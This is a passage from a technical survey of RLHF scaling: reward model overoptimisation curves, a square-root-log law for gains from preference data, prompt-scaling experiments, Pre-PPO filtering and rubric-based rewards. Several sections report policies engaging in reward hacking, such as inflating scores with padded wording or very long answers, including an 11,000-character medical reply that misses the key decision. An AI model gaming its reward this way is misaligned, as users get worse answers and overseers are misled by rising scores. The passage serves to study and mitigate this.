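Here α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The α term describes the early gain, and the β term describes how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and returns to zero by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

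One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado answer at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48.

Random error alone would not make quality fall. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. The share of the score gain that comes from quality is Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)), which is always positive, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better,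 which was true in its training data, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind.

Similar patterns appear in recent reinforcement learning runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a list of grading criteria supplied the reward, the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the score used for training climbed to 72%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), gold reward levelled off instead of declining, and 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. DPO-style methods are also affected, even though they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve above to their win rates.

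The rise and fall is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every response too high by the same constant. It still ranks responses perfectly, so using it for best-of-N selection does no harm.

### What the first curves left open about data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons repeatedly did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.686 for a single pass and 0.693 for guessing. One pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold score.

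They found no formula for the effect of data. As the reward model grew, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically, but their trends with data size were "not as cleanly described". The curves therefore showed that more comparisons permit more optimisation, but not how much more. The limit seemed to depend on the reward model and hardly at all on the policy, because policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

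### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula that includes the data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\Delta \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The derivation treats a policy as choosing among random draws. Suppose the true reward of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A response chosen without information about the rewards earns μ on average, so the gain Δ is how much more than μ a better-informed choice earns.

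The chance that a draw lies more than t standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among N draws, about N·e^(−t²/2) lie that high, and this number drops to one when t = √(2 log N). The best of N draws therefore lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. The exact averages are a little lower, at 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

The number of comparisons limits improvement because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. If a compared response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, the policy has on average at most 2pM useful candidates for that prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed the candidates' exact rewards, the gain could not exceed that of the best candidate.

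To make this precise, let Z be the gain of the best candidate, or zero if none beats the average. For any positive number t,

$$\exp\big(t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(tZ)\big] \le (1 + 2pM)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2\big)$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential curves upwards. The second replaces the maximum by a sum over all the candidates, each of which contributes e^(t²σ²/2) on average, and the added 1 covers the case where none beats the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

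$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ. The result is

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$$

The limit from the KL budget has a similar explanation. Restricting a policy to the top fraction q of its responses uses log(1/q) nats, so a budget of 3 nats is enough to keep only the top 5%. A budget of K nats is enough to keep only the top e^(−K), which is about as good as choosing the best of e^K draws and gains about σ√(2K).

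A policy can also spend its budget in other ways, and a standard inequality covers them all. The average of any function f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the gain. The old policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t and choosing the best t gives

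$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Mroueh had already proved this second limit for any reward whose distribution under the starting policy has tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, and it holds for every training algorithm. Fatter tails would allow larger gains. The limit from data is new. Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one sets the maximum gain.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound by constructing a dataset that comes close to the upper limit, which shows that the limit is not far too generous. They use all M comparisons to compare every pair in a fixed set of about √(2M) responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this produces a complete ranking of 774 responses. The policy then samples as many suitable ranked responses as its KL budget allows, up to e^K, and picks the highest-ranked one.

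Ranking √(2M) responses instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the construction comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. In this model, therefore, no algorithm could make the gain grow as a power of M. The law keeps the same form, with a different constant, when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The construction then ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and errors average out as the number of opponents grows.

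### What another doubling buys

The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly.

| Comparisons (M) | log M | √log M | Increase in √log M from doubling M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.40 | 2.53 | 5.3% |
| 6,000 | 8.70 | 2.95 | 3.9% |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 3.32 | 3.1% |
| 300,000 | 12.61 | 3.55 | 2.7% |
| 3,000,000 | 14.91 | 3.86 | 2.3% |

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. If gains grew with the square root of M, the same increase would multiply them by 22. Raising √log M by another 10% would take about 4.2 million comparisons in total. These percentages apply to √log M rather than to the measured gain, because the curve fitted to real results has its own intercept, but each doubling of the data still adds less reward than the one before.

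The law also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget prevents the policy from exploiting all the comparisons collected, while a larger one lets it move further than the data can guide it and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. In best-of-N, where K is close to log N − 1, this means increasing N in proportion to M.

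The advice gives a rate of growth but no starting value, because a developer cannot measure p directly. The theory also does not predict the fall in quality, because its constructed reward model makes the best possible estimate from the data, and excess optimisation against that model neither raises nor lowers quality. The warning about declining quality is based on experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues.

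"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain in gold score. A KL budget tuned on best-of-N could therefore stop a PPO run too early. In the paper's PPO runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

### The test with a 70-billion-parameter judge

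Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a larger version of the gold-model set-up. A 70B reward model supplied the preferences used to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A 4B policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, and the team divided the responses into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and trained each reward model for one pass over its data.

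For evaluation, the policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They also tried exponential tilting, which approximates the best solution of the KL-penalised objective by reweighting the sampled responses by their scores, without updating the policy.

They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks for ten values of M, with four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation each curve explains, for some of the settings.

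| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B (main setting) | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm. For the 0.6B model, the two fit about equally well, and with noisy labels the plain logarithm fit slightly better. Statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm for the two larger reward models trained on noiseless labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If both are scaled to start and end at the same points, they never differ by more than about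 4% of the total rise. Telling them apart reliably would take a much wider range of M or much less noise.

The test also did not check the exact minimum in the formula, min(log M, K). The largest N corresponds to about 8 nats, whereas log M reaches 12.6, so a gain that depended on exactly this minimum would have stopped rising at around 3,000 comparisons. The gain kept rising, which is consistent with the law only if p is well below 1 or the constants differ. The fits support the predicted growth of the peak, but they provide little evidence about the exact KL budget at which a developer should stop.

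### What the test leaves out

All the preferences came from one reward model. A third of the noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the labels had none of the systematic biases or disagreements found among people. Gao and colleagues warn in the 2023 version of their paper that such set-ups give only a lower bound on overoptimisation. A gold model also doesn't capture any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

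Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Best-of-N and tilting choose among responses that the starting policy produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step and can lead to responses that the starting policy would almost never have sampled. They also picked the best N using gold scores on the test prompts, which a developer would not have.

Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so M grew only when prompts were added. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from having more comparisons and how much from having more prompts. Hou and colleagues found that new questions improved a reward model more than extra solutions to old ones, so adding comparisons to the same prompts might bring even smaller gains.

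The largest gap is between the theory and the experiment. In the theory, the reward of one response gives no information about the reward of another, and a response that appears in no comparison counts as average. In the experiment, the reward model judged responses and prompts that were not in its training data, so the theory, taken literally, implies no gain. The experiment also used separate pairs, and learning only the winner of each pair would cap the gain at 0.56σ for any M. The reward models succeeded because they learned features that many responses share. The theory represents such transfer only through p, which the paper describes as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise. The close fit is therefore an empirical regularity that the theory suggested, and the proof does not explain why it holds for neural reward models.

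The rewards were not normally distributed either. For all four prompts that the team examined, the gold scores had a longer tail on the low side. This makes the fit more impressive empirically, but it also means the derivation explains the fit less well.

### Why estimating a reward is a different problem

Theories that assume shared features give much more optimistic rates. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of D known features of the prompt and response, so learning the reward means estimating D weights. With M comparisons, the error of the usual Bradley–Terry estimate is at most on the order of √(D/M), so 500 times as many comparisons reduce this bound by a factor of about 22.

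A policy can be poor even when the estimation error is small. The bound weights the error on each kind of response by how well the comparisons covered it, so the estimate can be badly wrong about responses that rarely appeared. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward may pick one of these. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible responses where this policy falls at least 0.1 short of the best one on average, however many comparisons are used.

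To fix this, they value each policy pessimistically, at the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, which penalises responses that the comparisons barely covered. If the data cover the best policy's responses well, the shortfall of the policy chosen this way also shrinks as √(D/M), and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. They see the KL penalty in RLHF as serving a similar purpose.

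The two theories also use different measures of improvement. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance to a fixed best policy. In their setting, the same D weights determine every reward, so each comparison helps to judge all responses, and the distance shrinks quickly. Aouad and colleagues measure the gain in reward over an average response when the rewards of different responses are unrelated. A better response always exists, but better ones become rarer very quickly. A perfect ranking of 100 responses gives a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, and measuring those responses more precisely adds nothing. Gaining one more standard deviation would require ranking nearly 30 times as many responses.

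Real reward models fall between these cases. They must share features across responses, or they would fail on new prompts, yet the measured gains grew only about logarithmically. Perhaps the reward models learned the common signs of quality early and needed more and more data to learn the rarer ones, but the experiment did not test this. WorldPM's power laws described a different quantity, the reward model's loss on held-out pairs, so they do not conflict with either result.

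The rate also depends on the objective. When the shortfall is of order √(D/M), getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that about 1/ε are enough when the objective includes a KL penalty and the starting policy has good coverage. Cutting the shortfall tenfold then takes ten times the data instead of a hundred times. The penalised objective is nearly flat around its best policy, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) points out that these fast rates assumed either directly observed rewards or Bradley–Terry preferences.

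### Collecting comparisons as the policy changes

The results so far mostly concern comparisons that a developer collects before training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of DPO that samples new responses from the current policy in each round and obtains labels for them. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons if they all come from the starting policy, but on the order of log(1/ε) if each round uses fresh ones. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many comparisons in the first case and only a fixed additional number in the second.

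The improvement comes from coverage. Each update moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter and the policy learns more from it. The proof requires each batch to be large enough to start this process, and it assumes a simple policy that depends on a fixed set of features.

This result requires shared features. Aouad and colleagues model responses as unrelated, and in that model choosing pairs adaptively could not raise the upper limit, because M comparisons still involve at most 2M responses. They leave adaptive collection with more realistic rewards to future work.

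The overoptimisation curves lead to a similar prediction. Gao and colleagues considered dividing a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages and training a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k, so four stages would add about 1.4βd. For α and β to stay the same, each new reward model must be as reliable around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, which would probably require new comparisons for each stage. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction and expected it to fail once the stages became too short.

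## Why adding prompts to RLHF often stops helping

Prompts for the reinforcement learning stage need no human labels, so they are much cheaper than comparisons, and a developer can now collect millions from public sources. In several experiments, however, adding more prompts improved the policy very little.

### Rising reward, level benchmarks

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for chat, maths and code, trained 9-billion-parameter policies on them with PPO, and tested the policies at intervals. The reward rose steadily throughout training, but accuracy on MATH and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose quickly at the start and then barely changed.

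Each later checkpoint had seen more prompts but had also trained for longer, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It does show that a steady supply of new prompts was not enough to keep the scores rising.

Sampling more responses to each prompt also brought diminishing gains. Going from 1 response to 4 gave most of the improvement, and scores on AlignBench, a test of chat quality, dropped significantly at 16. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the starting model averaged 50.7.

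| Reward model | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With PPO and the 9B reward model, quadrupling the rollouts added 0.7 points. Switching to the 32B reward model added 1.2 points without extra rollouts, and quadrupling the rollouts then added only 0.1. On AlignBench, however, the 9B reward model produced better policies, possibly because the 32B model had fitted noise in the human preferences. The choice between PPO and GRPO made almost no difference.

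Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. Gains also shrank as policies grew when the reward model was 200B, so having a reward model smaller than the policy doesn't fully explain the decline. Larger policies start from higher scores and have fewer mistakes left to correct, which may explain part of it.

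Hou and colleagues tentatively attribute the plateau to inaccurate reward models, but one of their results suggests that the training method also contributes. Best-of-N selection with the same reward models improved reasoning scores considerably more than PPO did, so the reward models could select better responses than the trained policies usually produced. Hou and colleagues advise collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy.

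### Five million prompts without a gain

The largest test of the number of prompts comes from ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with one million prompts and added five million more, mainly from open sources, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. A policy of about 25 billion parameters, trained with PPO on the combined set, scored 37.7 on the company's own test set, the same as a policy trained on the original million. During training on the combined set, performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

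To find out why, the team looked at the rewards. Verifiers scored the responses to some tasks. For the others, a generative reward model, which is a language model that gives its verdict as text, compared the policy's response with a reference response. It gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. Tasks such as creative writing have no correct solution, so the reference was the response that a Bradley–Terry reward model rated best among several from the model before reinforcement learning.

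About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5. This is implausibly high, since a response can hardly be more correct than a correct solution. On other tasks, Shen and colleagues found that RLHF only made the policy as good as choosing the best of five responses from the starting model. Many of the high-scoring responses they read were worse than the references and contained wording that raised the score without improving the answer. This reward hacking was more common and severe at higher scores. On much of the new data, the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

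### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Shen and colleagues responded with a filter they call Pre-PPO, which uses the scores from the failed run:

1. Take the reward-model score for each new prompt.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as maths or creative writing.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, which is roughly half a million.
4. Add them to the original million and train again from the start.

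Without the second step, the filter would mostly pick prompts from whichever domain typically gets the lowest scores from the reward model. A low score suggests that the policy still has something to learn and has not yet found a way to exploit the reward. But a faulty reference or an unanswerable prompt can also cause a low score, and the filter keeps those prompts too.

DPO gave better results without its most difficult pairs, whereas Pre-PPO selects difficult prompts. These findings are compatible because a difficult DPO pair pushes the policy towards one fixed response and away from another, even if the policy cannot distinguish them or the label is wrong. In PPO, the policy learns from responses it has just generated, so a difficult prompt does harm only if the reward is wrong.

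The team also changed the order of training. They first trained the policy on code alone, because unit tests are the hardest reward to exploit. They then gradually added maths prompts, and finished with the full mixture. The table compares training on the original million prompts with training that uses both changes.

| Policy | Test | Original prompts | Pre-PPO and code first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
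| 25B | Standard test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 25B | Harder test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| 150B | Standard test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 150B | Harder test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |
| 150B | Human evaluation | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |

The gains are consistent but modest for half a million additional prompts, and they are largest where answers can be checked. The 150B policy improved by 3.9 points in science and maths on the harder set and by 3.2 points in coding on the standard set. The overall gain in human evaluation was statistically significant (p = 0.01), although science and maths was the only one of the five categories to improve significantly on its own. The team chose each policy's best checkpoint by its score on the standard set, which inflates the scores there. The harder set therefore gives better evidence, even though the two sets share some prompts.

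Most of the improvement came from the filter, Pre-PPO, which alone raised the 150B policy's score on the harder set by 1.1 points. Starting with code and maths added another 0.3. The team selected the prompts using only the 25B policy, so a smaller model's scores were good enough to choose data for one six times its size. In the 25B runs, the filtered and original data gave similar results for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the policy trained on the filtered prompts kept improving until step 4,000, while the other levelled off.

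Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the 25B policy noticeably worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. Keeping more prompts adds ones with higher scores, where reward hacking was more common, but it also raises the new prompts' share of the data, from a third at 10% to more than 70% at 50%. A comparison with a random tenth of the new prompts would have shown how much selecting by score matters.

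### How long each reward kept working

The runs also showed how long each kind of reward remained useful:

| Source of the reward | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Programs that check the answer | Still improving at the end of training |
| Generative reward model with a correct solution | Around step 2,800 |
| Bradley–Terry model, or generative model without a correct solution | Around step 2,100, followed by a decline |

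This is why Shen and colleagues started with code and maths. They wanted the policy to do well on the tasks with reliable rewards before reward hacking began on the others. But each kind of reward scored different tasks, so differences between, say, coding and creative writing may explain part of the pattern.

They identify falling diversity as a second limit. The entropy of the policy's responses, which measures how varied they are, declined throughout training, so the policy learned less from each new prompt. In their experience, retraining the reward model on new comparisons did not solve this.

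To explain how the two problems interact, the team examined how finely each reward distinguishes between responses. They sampled five responses to each prompt and measured the largest edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) between any two. The generative reward model without a correct solution to refer to gave clearly different scores only to responses that differed a lot. Verifiers, and generative reward models that had a correct solution, also separated nearly identical responses, which matters because a right and a wrong calculation can differ by a single digit.

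From this they argue that early training on open-ended prompts teaches the policy coarse differences, and that its responses then become less varied before it can learn the finer distinctions that matter in maths and code. They measured the fall in entropy and the score gaps, but their causal explanation for why early maths and code help is a hypothesis, and they present it as one. They did not train policies on prompts ordered by edit distance, because they considered the measure too crude for that purpose and thought it would require too much computation.

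Two of their other findings do not fit this account well. Pre-PPO had removed maths and logic prompts with fine-grained differences, which should be valuable under this account, and restoring them brought a further small improvement. Diversity also changed unevenly, with responses more varied than the baseline's in creative writing and role-play but less varied in maths and code. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that large numbers of open-ended prompts do harm when the reward for them is unreliable.

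### Chat quality that rose with more prompts

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) seem to show the opposite in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no prior chat training, on chat prompts using PPO and a Skywork reward model. They used pools of about 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts and made 15 passes over each. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

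| Prompts | Training iterations | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 34.8 | 76.4 | 83.5 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 46.4 | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 61.2 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Chat quality kept rising as prompts were added, but 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in maths and code. Only 4.4% of the prompts in the 5,000-prompt pool were about maths or statistics, so the model can't have learned much new maths from them. Reinforcement learning more likely brought out abilities the model already had.

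Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a larger pool also meant longer training, because the number of passes was fixed. Their intermediate results for the 5,000-prompt run allow a rough comparison at similar training lengths. That policy scored 42.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after 20 iterations and 45.1 after 40, while the 3,000-prompt policy scored 46.4 after 30, so the larger pool had no visible advantage. Small differences between these scores mean little, because each pool size had only one run and the 5,000-prompt policy gained 16 points in its last 20 iterations. Longer training could still explain most of the apparent benefit of more prompts.

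The results are also compatible with a later plateau. The starting model had a lot to learn about chat, whereas Hou and colleagues started from one that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. Even the longest run sampled only about 61,000 responses, one for each use of a prompt.

The kind of prompt and the reward had a much clearer effect than the number of prompts. With the same reward model, training on 5,000 maths prompts gave an AlpacaEval score of 34.3, while 5,000 chat prompts gave 61.2. Policies trained with a verifier, which checked only whether the final answer was correct, scored no higher than 35.1. A larger set of prompts did not make up for this. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with a verifier on 230,000 prompts from many fields, scored 30.3.

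The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the 5,000-prompt chat policy's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, but the policy still scored well above the two verifier-trained policies.

### Changing the reward while keeping the prompts

The easiest way to test whether a plateau comes from the data, the reward or the algorithm is to change one of them at a time. For open-ended tasks, the evidence is strongest for the reward as the cause.

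*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The usual reward is a weighted sum. If sᵢ is 1 when a response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is a positive weight, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A response can therefore make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. In medical advice, reminding someone to drink water can earn as much reward as correctly telling them to go to hospital.

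A 4B policy trained this way with GRPO improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, when graded with detailed rubrics like those used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, that measure whether the response gets the main decision right. The policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

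More prompts could hardly have prevented this decline, because it started early. In a repeat of the training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, which used only 3,200 prompts.

The researchers then changed how the criteria were combined and left their wording alone. They sorted the criteria into a few groups, and a group earned its weight only if the response met every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent and criterion i holds with probability pᵢ, the benefit of making that criterion more likely is

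$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell} W_{\ell}} \prod_{j \in k,\ j \neq i} p_j$$

where W_k is the combined weight of the group k that contains criterion i. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, meeting the third earns only 0.12 times what it would earn under the plain sum, because 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the policy always meets the other two, the third earns three times as much. The policy gains most by completing a group and very little by collecting easy items from many groups.

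With the same prompts and criteria, this change raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one overall score based on the whole checklist raised it to 36.7. Several other changes did not help. Shortening responses by 42% left the score at 27.1, and a KL penalty restored it only by preventing the policy from learning much. Supervised fine-tuning on responses published with the same rubric dataset scored 66.3, so the data could support a better policy.

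None of the reinforcement learning runs got back to the untrained model's 54.1, so regrouping the criteria is only a partial remedy. In creative writing, by contrast, the plain weighted sum improved the policy by 16 points on a similar measure, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the difference. Language models did all the scoring, including on the criteria physicians wrote.

Generative reward models show similar effects. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories using online DPO, with a judge picking the better of two new responses to each prompt. They compared judges that only name the winner with "thinking" judges that reason in writing first. They measured true quality with a separate 32B model trained to predict Reddit votes on stories.

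The number of useful prompts depended on the judge. An 8B policy trained with a 4B judge that output only the winner reached its best quality at step 450 of about 460, or after roughly 86,000 prompts at 192 per step. The same kind of policy trained with a 4B thinking judge peaked at around step 130, after roughly 25,000 prompts, and then declined.

Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The highest-rated 4B policy was trained with the largest judge tested, at 14B. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report on reasoning models, describes a similar result for RLHF. It used the same recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest led to the best chat scores after correction for style. The policy trained with the 7B reward model raised its reward by writing longer and longer responses.

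A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. Thinking judges agreed with the 32B model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the best policies they produced were worse. In one experiment, a partly trained thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The 32B model also judged by only naming the winner, and it came from the same model family, so it may share the preferences of the judges it favoured. A different, larger model preferred stories from the policies trained with those judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Higher-rated runs could also lack variety. In one, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

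If any fixed reward eventually stops being useful as the policy changes, updating the reward during training should help. *EvoRS* (2026) tested this with an AI agent that revises the whole reward system, including how it combines scores, after examining the policy's recent responses. In writing and role-play, this produced better policies than even a comprehensive fixed reward system. It also reduced reward hacking and kept the scores informative.

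### When the prompts or the training method set the limit

Prompts can also stop providing useful signal. As a policy improves, it answers more of them equally well every time, leaving even a good judge little to compare. With a verifier, the answers to such a prompt usually all get the same reward, so the prompt has no effect. Rubric scores are rarely identical, however, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so small differences can count as much as large ones. Scores of 90, 91, 92 and 91 produce the same advantages as 40, 60, 80 and 60. If the small differences are errors by the judge, they affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would.

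Kim, Ho and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Tutor*, 2026) tried to restore the signal by making the prompts harder during training. They trained a 1.7B policy on 4,000 chat prompts for three epochs. At the start of each epoch, an 8B model compared two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If it found no difference in quality, it added one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric.

The average score on three instruction-following benchmarks was 49.1 before training, 50.5 after training on the original prompts, and 52.0 after training with the added requirements. Updating only the rubrics gave 51.0. Making the prompts harder in advance, without looking at the policy's responses, gave 50.2, so difficulty alone does not explain the gain. Kim and colleagues show that fixed prompts can limit how much a policy improves under a rubric reward. But the benchmarks mostly test whether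 a model can follow several requirements at once, which is what the added requirements train, so the method may help less with ordinary conversation.

When the prompt set is very small, the policy can also get worse on the score it is trained on, unlike in reward hacking. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run on 321 prompts in which the average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. The entropy of the policy's responses declined at the same time, and scores on 81 held-out prompts fell from a peak of 0.795 to 0.629. It is unclear from this run whether more prompts would have prevented the decline or whether training had become unstable for other reasons.

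The training method can also cause an early plateau if it holds the policy too close to its starting point. Raychev and colleagues varied β, which sets the strength of this restraint in DPO, using a judge that only named the winner. The peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest restraint they tried. Over this range, weakening the restraint improved the policy as well as raising the judge's own ratings of it. The best β will depend on how reliable the judge is.

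## How reasoning accuracy grows with more problems and with repetition

In ByteDance's RLHF experiments, test scores were still rising at the end of training only on tasks where a program checked the answers. A reliable verifier also makes the effect of data easier to study, because reward hacking interferes less with the results. A developer can train the policy further by adding problems or by repeating existing ones, which avoids the work of writing and checking new ones.

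### A power law for the error rate

Tan and colleagues used GRPO to train 63 Qwen2.5 language models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 maths problems. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained, and others were instruct models, which had also been trained to follow instructions. The team ran each configuration three times, ordered the problems from easy to difficult, and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same collection.

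For each model, the error rate fell roughly as a power of the amount of data:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N)$$

L is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, D is the number of training problems, and N is the number of parameters. The intercept E(N) sets the level of a model's errors, and the slope k(N) sets how fast they fall as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the error rate by 2^(−k). With k = 0.1, for example, each doubling cuts the error rate by about 7%, so a model that got 50% of problems wrong would get 46.7% wrong after one doubling and 43.5% after two. Halving its errors would take about 1,000 times as much data.

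The slope rises with model size towards a limit:

$$k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K_max. Tan and colleagues estimated K_max and N₀ with two fits. In the first, they used the early part of each model's training to predict the rest. In the second, they used the models up to 32B to predict the slope for the 72B model. For base models, the first fit gave K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 11.5 billion parameters, and the second gave 0.163 and 17 billion. The table shows what these constants imply.

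| Parameters | k (early-training fit) | k (smaller-models fit) | Cut in error rate per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 7B | 0.051 | 0.048 | 3.2–3.5% |
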